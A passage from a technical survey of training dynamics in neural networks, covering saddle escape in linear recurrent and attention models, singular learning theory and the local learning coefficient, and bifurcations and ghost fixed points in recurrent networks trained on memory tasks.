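The drop gets sharper as c\* approaches zero. Bordelon and colleagues solve a simplified case in which u stays at 1 and only c learns. In the limit c\* → 0, the rate of change of c is proportional to −1/c², so c³ falls linearly to zero. Starting from 1, c falls only to 0.79 after half of the total time, then to 0.46 after 90 per cent and 0.1 after 99.9 per cent. The memory length grows from 1 to about 2.2 in the first nine tenths of training and to infinity in the last tenth. The curve steepens without limit until c reaches zero, unlike a sigmoid, which flattens as it nears its target. Bordelon and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit exists when u learns too.

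A linear system bifurcates at c = 0 without forming separate attractors. The plateau occurs as training approaches this boundary rather than when it crosses it. If c\* is above zero and the steps are infinitely small, training can't cross, because the term u⁴/(2c) creates an infinitely high barrier at the boundary. A finite step can jump over the barrier, and the growing sensitivity near the boundary makes this more likely.

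Other targets make the eigenvalues move in more complicated ways. When the network learns a damped oscillation from very small weights, two outliers emerge one after the other on the negative real axis, collide, and move off as a complex pair. The network still has its single attractor after the collision, but the state now spirals into it. This is not a bifurcation of the state dynamics, though it might look like one to someone who watched only the eigenvalues.

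Large initial weights can remove the need for a new slow mode. With σ = 0.98, the bulk already contains the eigenvalue for a target with c\* = 0.3, and the read-in and read-out weights can mix existing timescales to imitate the target. In one such run, the eigenvalues didn't visibly move. For very wide networks in this "lazy" regime, Bordelon and colleagues prove that c\* has to lie between 1 − σ and 1 + σ.

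Noise inside the network changes the first phase. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) shows that weight components along noisier directions of the state grow more slowly, so the weights align with the quieter directions. A linear network can avoid noise this way, but it can't correct the errors noise causes, as a latch does.

### Learning the recurrence in discrete time

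*Towards a theory of learning dynamics in deep state space models* (Smékal, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a one-layer linear SSM. Taking the Fourier transform of the sequence turns the recurrence into a separate multiplication at each frequency. When the transition matrix is fixed and the state is one-dimensional, the input and output weights obey the two equations of Saxe and colleagues, and their product rises along the same sigmoid. The strength s becomes the correlation between input and target, summed over frequencies. The loss still plateaus and then drops, even though the hidden-state dynamics stay fixed during training.

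Smékal and colleagues also derive that a state with N identical components learns about N times as fast as a state with one. This factor appears if all components share one weight, because that weight's gradient is summed over the N components. If each component has its own weights, the growth rate at the saddle is the same for every N, and a larger state speeds up learning only because N small products add up to a larger starting value. Their main results do not cover how the transition matrix is learned.

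Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, include it. Their network reads T inputs and produces one output at the end. For a single mode, let p be the product of the input and output weights, b the recurrent factor, and s(i) the correlation between the input at step i and the target. The loss is

½ Σ (s(i) − p bᵀ⁻ⁱ)², summed over i from 1 to T.

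The last input doesn't pass through b, so p grows first from a small start, like a mode of strength s(T). The gradient for b is proportional to p, so it stays tiny until p has grown. Earlier inputs are multiplied by higher powers of b, so as long as b is below 1, the model learns strong and recent correlations first.

That is a problem for memory tasks, as a short calculation that is not in the paper illustrates. Suppose only the first of ten inputs matters, so the loss is ½(1 − p b⁹)². If the input weight, output weight and recurrent weight b all start at 0.1, the network takes about 15 million τ to leave the saddle. If b starts at 0.9 instead, it takes only a few τ. In both cases the network learns the ten-step task perfectly, but b ends above 1, at about 1.2 and 1.3. The recurrence has then lost its one attractor, and the state grows without bound on longer sequences.

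Proca and colleagues confirm several predictions without assuming aligned weights. Networks trained to add four noisy inputs converged to a recurrent factor of 1 and could then add a hundred inputs. Networks trained to average four inputs also learned a factor of 1, but they learned to divide by four as well, so their error grew with sequence length.

Proca and colleagues also report "phase transitions", which occur between networks trained on slightly different tasks, not within any single training run. In these tasks, the last input calls for one setting of the weights and the earlier inputs for another. As they varied the balance between the two, the final value of b jumped from near zero to a value at which the network used the earlier inputs.

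### Several drops in linear attention

Zhang, Singh and colleagues found the same mechanism in attention layers without the softmax (*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, 2025). In their task, each prompt contains example pairs of inputs x and outputs y that follow a linear rule, and the model has to predict y for one more x. The rule is different for every prompt.

If a single matrix replaces the separate key and query matrices, the trained weights enter the output as a product of two factors. Training from small weights then gives one plateau, whose length grows with the logarithm of the inverse initial scale, followed by one abrupt drop in the loss. With separate keys and queries of rank one, there are three factors, and the fixed points of training correspond to 2ᴰ different functions that the layer can compute, where D is the dimension of x. In runs with D =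 4, the loss fell in four steps separated by plateaus. At each drop, one attention head learned another principal direction of the inputs, starting with the direction of largest variance. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning. The first plateau is also longer with three small factors, because each factor's rate of change is a product of two small numbers. Its length grows roughly as the inverse of the initial scale.

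Linear attention is an unusually clean test case. Written as a linear recurrence, it keeps a running sum of products of values and keys, so its transition matrix is the identity for any weights. The loss drops four times during training even though this matrix never changes.

Zhang and colleagues also observed one drop and several drops, respectively, in the corresponding softmax models, but their exact theory covers only the linear ones. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention training from small weights as passing near a series of saddles. In the first stage, one pair of weight matrices grows into a rank-one structure, while the key and query weights stay near their initial size because their gradient vanishes to first order. Singular learning theory offers another, statistical account of such stages.

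### Saddles with and without bifurcations

A saddle is a fixed point of the training flow, while a bifurcation in the classical account is a change in the hidden-state dynamics, and either can occur without the other.

| | Same attractors throughout | Attractors change |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves a saddle | Leaky integrator, linear attention | Tanh unit whose recurrent weight is a product ab |
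| No saddle | One-layer regression | Two-step recurrence that learns a factor of 1.1 |

The examples in the right-hand column were constructed for this report. The lower one uses Proca and colleagues' loss with T = 2 and p fixed at 1, and its target weights the first input by 1.1 and the second by 1. The loss is then ½(1.1 − b)², and b starts at zero and approaches 1.1 exponentially. When b passes 1, at 2.4τ, the recurrence loses its only attractor. The loss has fallen to 0.005 by then and shows no plateau or jump.

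The tanh unit shows why timing alone can't establish that a bifurcation caused a drop in loss. Let h(t+1) = tanh(ab h(t)), and suppose a and b are trained on the loss ½(2 − ab)², which depends only on the weights. When ab starts at 10⁻⁶, the loss stays almost flat until about 3τ and is nearly zero by 4.2τ. At 3.6τ, ab passes 1 and the unit goes through a pitchfork bifurcation, which creates two new attractors. Saved checkpoints would show these attractors appearing as the loss falls, even though they have no influence on it.

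In a real network the loss depends on the hidden state, so a saddle and a bifurcation can both contribute to the same drop in loss. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) develops a theory of how slow, feedback-driven learning can change the dynamical regime of a nonlinear network. But attributing a drop to a bifurcation requires evidence that the new attractors affect the output, as well as a match in time.

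The training flow can itself bifurcate. Vastola and Rajan add a penalty on large read-in and read-out weights. For c\* = 0.2, a natural decay rate of 1 and no noise, the growth rate at zero weights turns negative when the penalty strength exceeds 0.83. The saddle then becomes a stable point, and the network stays there. With a noise level of 1, the threshold falls to 0.62. The penalty strength is a setting of the experiment, and again the hidden state gains no attractor as it varies.

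### Inputs, optimisers and tasks outside the theory

Most of these calculations assume uncorrelated inputs, unlimited data and infinitely small steps. They also apply the same transition matrix at every position, so none of them covers a selective model such as Mamba.

Adam can escape a saddle much faster than plain gradient descent. For the single mode with s = 1, initial weights a = b = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent needs about 6,900 steps to learn half of the mode. Adam needs about 700 because it moves each weight by roughly 0.001 per step even where the gradient is tiny, and a smaller starting value hardly delays it. Plateaus can still occur with Adam, as they did in Li and colleagues' tanh network, but formulas for their length under gradient descent don't apply to models trained with Adam.

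Discrete tasks are harder for the theory to explain. In all the linear models, learning starts from a correlation between single inputs and the target. For parity over two or more random bits, that correlation is zero for every bit, so every s is zero and the equations predict no learning.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem*, get around this by giving the model ready-made features. Each task is to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 32. The solvable model receives these parities as inputs and only has to learn how strongly to use each one, again through a product of two weights. It learns common tasks first, just as strong modes are learned first. A real network also needs time to discover each feature, so the model includes one constant to account for this, fitted to a network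 that learned a single task. With this constant, the model predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five tasks, and an equivalent check worked for a transformer. However, the networks see all the bits at once, and the positions of the three relevant bits are fixed for each task, so they never have to carry a running parity along a sequence of arbitrary length.

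## Statistical theory of training stages in transformers: bifurcations and singular learning theory

Saddle-point models follow the weights through training, whereas Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory compares regions of weights. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it as data arrive. The updated distribution is called the posterior. As the number of samples n grows, most of the posterior probability can move from one region to another within a fairly narrow range of n. Several research groups have asked whether the stages of ordinary training come from the same competition between regions.

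### Free energy and the learning coefficient

A region's probability depends on its lowest loss L and on how much room it has near that loss. After n samples, a set of weights contributes in proportion to exp(−n × loss), so the weights that matter are roughly those with a loss within 1/n of L. For small ε, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of L shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The region's probability is therefore roughly proportional to exp(−nL) n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the region's free energy,

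F ≈ nL + λ log n,

and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior, the distribution assumed before any data arrive.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a measure of complexity for neural networks. If the loss near a minimum is w², the weights with loss below ε fill an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A nondegenerate minimum with d weights has λ = d/2, and redundancy among the weights lowers it. The coefficient does not measure curvature, because 100w² has the same λ as w².

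Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, while region B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 6. Over n samples, B's total loss is 0.01n lower, but its λ log n term is 4 log n higher. These differences are equal when n = 400 log n, near n = 3,230.

| n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 131.4 | About 45 million to 1 for A |
| 3,230 | 339.2 | 339.2 | Even |
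| 5,000 | 517.0 | 501.1 | About 8 million to 1 for B |

Between about 2,970 and 3,500 samples, the odds go from 10 to 1 in favor of A to 10 to 1 in favor of B. A constant of 3 against B would move the switch to about 3,570 samples. Both regions exist throughout and each region's loss stays the same, so only their probabilities change.

### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the formula on a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss is zero at several arrangements in which the arrows form a regular polygon. In the pentagon, five inputs have an arrow each and the network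 does not represent the sixth.

The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon constrains three more parameters than the pentagon, and each adds 1/2 to λ. With a prior term that penalizes the hexagon by 2.75, the formula predicts that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at n = 601. Without that term, the switch would be near n = 445, so the constants matter at this scale. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior on ten datasets for each n and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is a strong test because they derived both values of λ instead of fitting them.

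They also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of data. The loss plateaued at the arrangements they had classified, and the estimated λ rose each time the loss dropped. They observed eight kinds of transition and proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that a Bayesian transition between the same two regions underlies every transition in training. Their free-energy curves support this for six of the eight. For the other two, the Bayesian transition would occur at such small n that the analysis is inconclusive.

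Not every transition in the posterior appears in SGD training. Chen and colleagues confirmed a transition from the pentagon to the hexagon in the posterior but never saw SGD make it. With the 1,000 training samples they used, their formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon. They suggest that SGD may be very unlikely to make the move at any one step.

The number of samples was also fixed during each run. According to the formula, the switch from one of the squares to the pentagon occurs at about n = 380, but with 1,000 samples SGD stayed near that square for a while before leaving it. Here training time had the effect that increasing n has in the theory, and no formula converts one into the other.

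### Stages in two small transformers

Interest in sudden changes inside transformers owes much to induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). When a token A appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token B that followed A the first time and raises the predicted probability of B. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, the ability to use information from the prompt without changing the weights.

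Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ through the training of two models. The language model has about 3 million parameters and two attention layers with no other layers between them. The regression model has about 50,000 parameters and learns from prompts of example pairs, each prompt following its own linear rule. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ at many checkpoints by a random walk that starts from the saved weights. When the loss landscape around those weights is flatter, the loss rises less along the walk and the estimate is lower. They smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope was close to zero.

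| Stage | Training steps | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common three- and four-token sequences; starts to use position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads come to attend to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| Language 5 | From 17,000 | None |
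| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts about zero |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | In-context learning |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights go to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same, spreading to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | From 320,000 | None |

Only two of the eight boundaries are clearly visible in the loss, at the start and end of the second regression stage. The others include the start of induction-head formation in the language model. Five training runs per model gave similar divisions, although the last language stage split further in three of the language model's runs. The boundaries also depend on the smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the use of a logarithmic time axis. Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and a match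 is easier to find when a stage lasts tens of thousands of steps.

Individual components may change more gradually than the table suggests. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from each other's outputs in the second language stage, before their attention patterns changed measurably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, warns more generally that a sharp change in the loss does not imply an abrupt change in any one component.

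The estimated λ fell in the third language stage and in the third and fourth regression stages. These decreases don't fit a switch from A to B, in which λ rises as the loss falls. If two regions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy at every n above 1, so there is no critical n and the formula can't explain when the change happens. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this comparison to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. The free-energy gap between two solutions with similar training loss is then the difference in λ times log n, which explains a preference for the simpler solution but not the delay before the network generalises.

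The title of Hoogland and colleagues' paper has changed along with its claim. Carroll, a co-author, presented the first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, as evidence that in-context learning emerges in discrete stages. The latest title has "and" where an earlier one had "drives", which is closer to the evidence because the paper leaves establishing a causal connection to future work.

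### How reliable are the estimates?

Lau and colleagues' estimator is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at the checkpoint),

where β sets how strongly the walk responds to the loss. The walk also has a spring of strength γ that pulls it back to the checkpoint. Without the spring, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) at the minimum of w² and 1/(4nβ) at the minimum of w⁴, so the estimator returns 1/2 and 1/4 as it should.

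With the spring, curvature comes back in. A short calculation shows that a direction with loss ½aw² adds

½ × nβa/(nβa + γ)

to the estimate. It counts fully only if its curvature a is much larger than γ/(nβ). Hoogland and colleagues' language-model estimates used nβ ≈ 21.7 and, according to their text, γ = 100, so a direction with a curvature of 4.6 counts for half of what it should. (A table in the same appendix gives 200, which would double that threshold.) A rise in the estimate could therefore come from directions becoming steeper, with no change in the true λ. In the regression model, however, the estimate and standard measures of curvature often moved in opposite directions, and the curvature measures missed three of the four boundaries. Curvature alone does not explain those results.

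A more basic problem is that λ is defined only at a minimum, and weights are rarely at one in the middle of training. The walk can then find lower losses nearby and return a negative estimate, which is impossible for a true λ. Chen and colleagues got negative values at their most degenerate arrangements, though the estimates were still in the correct order. Hoogland and colleagues answer that a strong enough spring gives stable estimates throughout training, but they call the theoretical explanation an open problem. The estimate may describe a simpler loss for which the current weights are already at a minimum. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) partly supports this idea by proving that the walk stays close to the one it would take on a simplified data distribution, provided the gradients on the two distributions barely differ.

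The standard walk can also fail without warning, returning plausible but inaccurate values when its step size is too large, according to *From Global to Local* (2025). A version that rescales each weight's step gave more consistent curves for individual attention heads, and its failures were visible. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial" and reports tuning the walk for stability. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects to the spring as an ad hoc addition and proposes a different measure of local volume that needs far fewer samples. The choice of neighbourhood also matters in principle, because enlarging it can lower λ but never raise it, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes.

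### Gradient training and Bayesian updating

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not show that SGD tends toward the regions where a Bayesian posterior concentrates. The posterior weights all regions at once, however far apart they are, while gradient descent has to move from one to another. Chen and colleagues say that there is no necessary relation between transitions in the posterior and transitions in SGD training, and their missing hexagon is an example. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, describes it as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in SGD.

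Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, was sceptical of the theory's significance, especially for explaining why networks generalise. In reply, Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested stating at the outset the gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently offers. People would then be less surprised that it addresses something other than what interests some or most of them.

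The formula can also be inaccurate even in the Bayesian case. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that its errors at finite n may be exponentially large in a network with many parameters, and that its guarantees require exact degeneracy. For example, the loss 0.001w² + w⁴ has λ = 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But with far fewer than a million samples, most of the posterior lies further out, where the quartic term dominates, and the minimum behaves as if λ were 1/4. Real networks may have many directions that are nearly flat in this way.

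The best evidence for a connection comes from models that allow a direct comparison of theory and training. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a Bayesian theory of how an attention layer learns to copy a token from its context as the number of training sequences increases. For linear attention, the theory predicts that the layer starts to average over the context at about 100 sequences and that the copying pattern then sharpens gradually. For softmax attention, it predicts a jump from uniform attention to copying, with a sharp drop in the loss. Models trained with Adam matched these predictions closely. But the experiments compare models trained on different amounts of data, so they support the theory's account of the end of training more than its account of the stages before it.

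In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied stages within individual training runs of transformers trained on a limited set of regression tasks. When the set had intermediate diversity, the models first behaved like ridge regression, a method that works for any task, and later specialised in the tasks they had seen. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a move from a simpler solution to a more complex one with lower loss, and their estimates of λ were consistent with this. A saddle theory in which networks learn simple functions first would also predict that order.

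### Three meanings of "bifurcation"

Papers on these stages use "bifurcation" for changes in quite different systems.

| System | What varies | What changes at the bifurcation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The weights, during training | The attractors of the state |
| Training flow | The data or settings, usually between runs | The points where the weights can come to rest |
| Fitted probe | The representations and the probe's precision | The best positions of the probe's cluster centres |

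**Hidden-state dynamics.** This is the classical meaning of "bifurcation". A transformer has no fixed-size state along the sequence, so researchers usually apply the idea across layers instead. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) treats training as the control parameter for the flow of representations through the layers of Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 154 saved checkpoints. It reports that the flow passes from a "drifting" to a "working" phase during training. *On the Structure of Stationary Solutions to McKean-Vlasov Equations* (2025) proves that pitchfork bifurcations occur in an idealised model of a noisy transformer, but its control parameter is the strength of the interaction between tokens, and the model is not trained. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses "bifurcation" more loosely, for the depth at which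 the representations of different readings of an ambiguous input separate, a little over a fifth of the way through each of three models. This isn't a bifurcation in the mathematical sense, because no parameter passes a critical value.

**Equilibria of the training flow.** Here the weights are the state, and a bifurcation creates or destroys places where they can rest. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) works this out for a network whose modes learn independently, with a penalty of strength β on large weights. For four layers and a mode of target strength 1, the learned strength x is stationary when

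x − 1 + β/√x = 0.

Above β ≈ 0.385, this equation has no positive solution and the mode stays at zero. A saddle-node bifurcation at that value creates two positive solutions for smaller β, one unstable and one stable. At β = 0.2, the unstable solution is 0.044 and the stable one is 0.77. Zero is also stable, so a mode that starts below 0.044 needs noise to push it past that value.

*Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) presents a theorem that a typical gradient system has only two kinds of bifurcation, the saddle-node and the heteroclinic flip, when a single parameter varies. In a flip, all the equilibria survive, but a path leaving one of them now leads somewhere else. A pitchfork is a special case that requires a symmetry or the adjustment of a second parameter.

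If the data distribution and settings stay fixed during a run, the loss landscape does not change. The weights can leave one saddle and approach another, as in *Focus and Dilution*, without a bifurcation of the training flow. The switch from region A to region B isn't a bifurcation of this kind either, because both minima exist before and after the switch.

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) uses a probe that fits K cluster centres to a network's hidden representations during training. The clusters share one precision β, the inverse of their assumed variance. When β is low, the best position for every centre is the overall mean. When β exceeds 1 divided by the largest variance of the representations in any direction (0.25 if that variance is 4), this arrangement loses stability in a pitchfork bifurcation and the centres spread apart.

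The threshold depends only on variance, so a probe can cross it even if the representations contain no clusters. If all the centres are at the mean, the best-fitting β is 1 divided by the average variance over all directions. This average is below the largest variance unless the representations vary equally in every direction, so a well-fitted probe will cross the threshold for almost any data. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the largest variance is about 380 times the average, and Yang reports that a probe attached directly to this layer is past the threshold from the start.

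Yang's grokking experiments confirm that the crossing alone predicts little. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 97. In the standard setting, the probe crossed its threshold at about step 37, but accuracy on unseen sums did not jump until about step 8,900. Reducing weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, from 1.0 to 0.3 left the crossing at about step 36 but delayed the jump to about step 38,000. With no weight decay, the crossing came at the same time, but the network had not generalised when training ended at step 50,000. Those runs may have been too short, since runs with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps to generalise. Yang interprets the long gap as a slow escape from a state that became unstable at the crossing. But the crossing was the same in runs that generalised and runs that did not, and what followed depended on weight decay.

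Yang's result on sparse autoencoders is more informative. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Features that matched a part of speech well at step 1,000 of 20,000 tended to match one well at the end, with a rank correlation of 0.41 over three runs. However, the language model's weights were frozen, so this result describes the autoencoder's training, not the language model's.

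A change detected with a probe in one model may also be absent from another model of the same family. Using a different probe, *The Ignition Index* (2026) found a change point at step 256 in Pythia-410M but none in Pythia-1.4B.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Hidden-state bifurcations, saddle escape and a Bayesian switch are all compatible with a loss that plateaus and then drops, and with a sequence of stages from simple to complex. Other observations distinguish better between these explanations.

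| Observation | New attractors in the hidden state | Saddle escape | Bayesian switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller initial weights | No general prediction | Longer plateau | No effect on the critical n |
| More training samples | No general prediction | Little effect once the correlations are accurate | Can change which region is preferred |
| Higher λ after the drop | No prediction | Expected where complexity grows | Expected |
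| Errors in the hidden state shrink after the drop | Expected | No prediction | No prediction |

The free-energy formula is particularly weak on timing because it contains no training steps. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used the training dynamics of a simplified transformer to derive how long an induction head takes to appear. They proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace and found that only three of those dimensions account for the head's appearance. The time it takes grows with the square of the context length. A Bayesian account could still explain why the solution with an induction head is preferable, but it would need something like this calculation to predict when training reaches it.

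The learning coefficient also cannot detect attractors, because it depends only on the loss as a function of the weights. The tanh unit with recurrent weight ab and loss ½(2 − ab)² gains two attractors as ab passes 1. A feedforward network that multiplies its input by a and then by b has no hidden state but can have the same loss. The two models therefore have the same λ at every minimum, and the estimator would return the same curve for both throughout training.

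## Training experiments on nonlinear recurrent networks

Eisenmann and colleagues, and later Hazelden and Shea-Brown, matched individual loss jumps to bifurcations in networks that learned to reproduce time series, fixed points or orbits. Memory tasks are a harder test because the network has to carry an input through a delay before it answers. On these tasks, some networks learn abruptly without a bifurcation, and in one case a bifurcation ended learning. The most likely example of attractors forming during training comes from a parity experiment that did not test for them.

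### Slow points and fixed points in delayed addition

Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Recurrent Neural Networks Suddenly Learn?*, attributed the end of the search phase, their term for a long plateau in accuracy, to "high-dimensional bifurcations". A year later, Haputhanthri and colleagues wrote about geometric restructuring instead, which is a change in the layout of slow points that may or may not involve a bifurcation.

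Their main task, delayed addition, is the one described earlier, in which a network stores two numbers and reports their sum. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and arrive in the first half of a 40-step trial, and the answer has to be within 0.04 of the correct sum. Of 20 piecewise-linear networks trained for 3,000 epochs, 19 learned the task.

Networks did not always restructure and improve at the same time. In one run, the loss spiked near epoch 800 of a search phase that lasted about 2,500 epochs, then returned to its old level. But a second arm of slow points had appeared, which later grew into the plane-like layout that the network used to solve the task. Anyone who inspected the network only at lasting drops in the loss would have missed this step.

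To count fixed points exactly, Haputhanthri and colleagues used rank-one networks, whose recurrent matrix is a column vector times a row vector. A single number κ determines such a network's behaviour and follows dκ/dt = f(κ), with a fixed point wherever f is zero. Of 100 such networks, 97 learned the task. They typically developed a range of κ over which f was close to zero, so that a stored value barely drifted before the trial ended. Accuracy rose with the width of this flat range (average rank correlation 0.87) but had no clear relation to the number of fixed points. About a fifth of the networks had only one fixed point, both while the flat range grew and afterwards.

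The average number of fixed points jumped at the end of the search phase, so bifurcations often accompanied learning, although some networks learned without them. The estimate that a fifth did so may be too high. The count relied on sign changes of f across 100 values of κ between −3 and 3, about 0.06 apart, so it can miss a pair of fixed points that lies between neighbouring values where f is near zero. But such a pair would hardly affect the network's answer, because the state drifts at almost the same speed with or without it.

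### Learning with the ghost of a fixed point

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, worked out how abrupt learning can happen close to a bifurcation without crossing it. Their model has one state variable and one trainable parameter r:

dκ/dt = κ² + r.

For negative r there is a stable fixed point at −√(−r) and an unstable one at √(−r). They meet and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation at r = 0. For small positive r there is no fixed point, but the state still moves very slowly near zero, and this slow region is the ghost. A state that starts at zero escapes in time π/(2√r).

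The task is to output 0 until time T and 1 from then until 2T. The ideal value is r\* = π²/(4T²), which makes the state escape at T. If the output switches when the state escapes, the loss is |T − π/(2√r)| for r above r\*/4. Below r\*/4, the output never switches within the trial, so the loss stays at T and the gradient is zero.

Above r\*, the gradient is proportional to r^(−3/2), so it grows as r falls towards its target. With very small training steps, r^(5/2) falls at a constant rate, much as the cube of the decay rate did in the linear integrator of Bordelon and colleagues. If training starts at 10r\*, the loss takes about 97.7 per cent of the training time to fall by half and the remaining 2.3 per cent to fall to zero. Because r stays positive throughout, the loss curve has a plateau and a drop without a bifurcation.

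A step that is too large near the minimum can push r below r\*/4, where learning stops. Dinc and colleagues calculate that this happens at learning rates above (3π⁴/32)T⁻⁵. A delay ten times as long therefore requires a learning rate 100,000 times smaller, or 10,000 times smaller if the loss is averaged over the trial. Even this failure doesn't require a bifurcation, because r\*/4 is positive.

A rank-one network of 100 units trained on the same task behaved similarly. At a low learning rate, its loss dropped abruptly as a ghost formed, and it had exactly one fixed point after every epoch. At a higher learning rate, it went through a saddle-node bifurcation, after which the gradient almost vanished and the network never recovered.

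The classical account fits delayed cue discrimination better. In this task, a network receives a cue of +1 or −1 and must report it after a delay. In a rank-two network, the first sharp drop in the loss coincided with a bifurcation that created two attractors, one for each answer. The network could then distinguish the cues but answered too early. A second drop coincided with the appearance of two ghosts, one for each cue, which delayed the answer. A network without the rank restriction also gained two new fixed points during its early drop in loss. Later, a ghost delayed one answer and a curved path through state space delayed the other.

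The two attractors appeared when the task required a choice between two outputs, and the ghosts appeared when it required a delay of known length. The delay was only five times a unit's time constant, short enough for a slow region to bridge easily. But a ghost has a fixed escape time, so it can't hold a memory indefinitely the way a latch can. These runs also show only that the changes coincide, because nobody prevented the bifurcation to see whether the first drop would still occur.

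### Bifurcation boundaries and the forget gate

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, Rehmer and Kroll mapped the weights at which bifurcations occur and did not train networks on memory tasks. For a single ordinary tanh unit, they found large gradients along these boundaries and small ones elsewhere. In one example, the best recurrent weight was about 0.53, and gradient descent started at 1.02, just past the boundary. The large gradient there moved the weights into a flat region, and they returned only slowly.

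They then added a forget gate, which is a central part of LSTMs and gated recurrent units:

h(t+1) = z h(t) + (1 − z) tanh(w h(t) + b).

The gate z lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the state. Rehmer and Kroll tested about 24 million settings of a two-unit network without a gate, with every weight and bias between −1.6 and 1.6. About 40 per cent fell outside the region they classify as having one globally stable fixed point, compared with about 12 per cent for a network with a gate. They conclude that gated networks are easier to train because these networks rarely undergo a bifurcation.

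Their equation supports the narrower conclusion that a forget gate can't add, remove or move a fixed point. At a fixed point, h(t+1) equals h(t), so the gate cancels and the equation reduces to h = tanh(w h + b). The same cancellation works for any number of units. The gate therefore doesn't shift the boundaries at which new fixed points appear. For one unit with b = 0, two attractors replace one at w = 1 with or without the gate.

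The gate moves the boundary at which the unit starts to alternate between two values from w = −1 to w = −(1 + z)/(1 − z). With the usual starting gate biases of 1 and 2, the new boundary is at about −6.4 and −15.8 respectively, far outside the normal range of weights. Gating makes unwanted oscillations less likely but leaves the bifurcation that creates a latch easy to reach. The count of 12 per cent may also omit some latches, because Rehmer and Kroll classified each setting by one fixed point, and a network can have a second attractor elsewhere.

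*Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* replaces the usual idea of exploding gradients with a measure of how smooth the loss is, which is also relevant to regions where many local minima lie close together. It treats the need to learn attractors as separate from vanishing gradients. According to Haputhanthri and colleagues, the attractors were found by running networks for longer than usual and recording where the state ended up.

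A diagram made this way can show a slow point as a fixed point, and it omits any attractor that the chosen starting states don't reach. Comparing it with a loss curve therefore gives only weak evidence, whether or not the changes coincide. It also can't be compared directly with a map of gradients, because training may never cross a boundary where the gradient is steep, and end states may change where it isn't.

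### Interventions on the hidden-state dynamics

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the dynamics on purpose. Haputhanthri and colleagues added a penalty called temporal consistency regularization (TCR), which makes some units change slowly:

penalty = (λ/T) Σ (x_i(t) − x_i(t−1))²,

summed over the T steps of a trial and over the chosen units, usually half of the network. In delayed addition, more networks left the search phase with the penalty than without it, and a larger λ shortened the phase.

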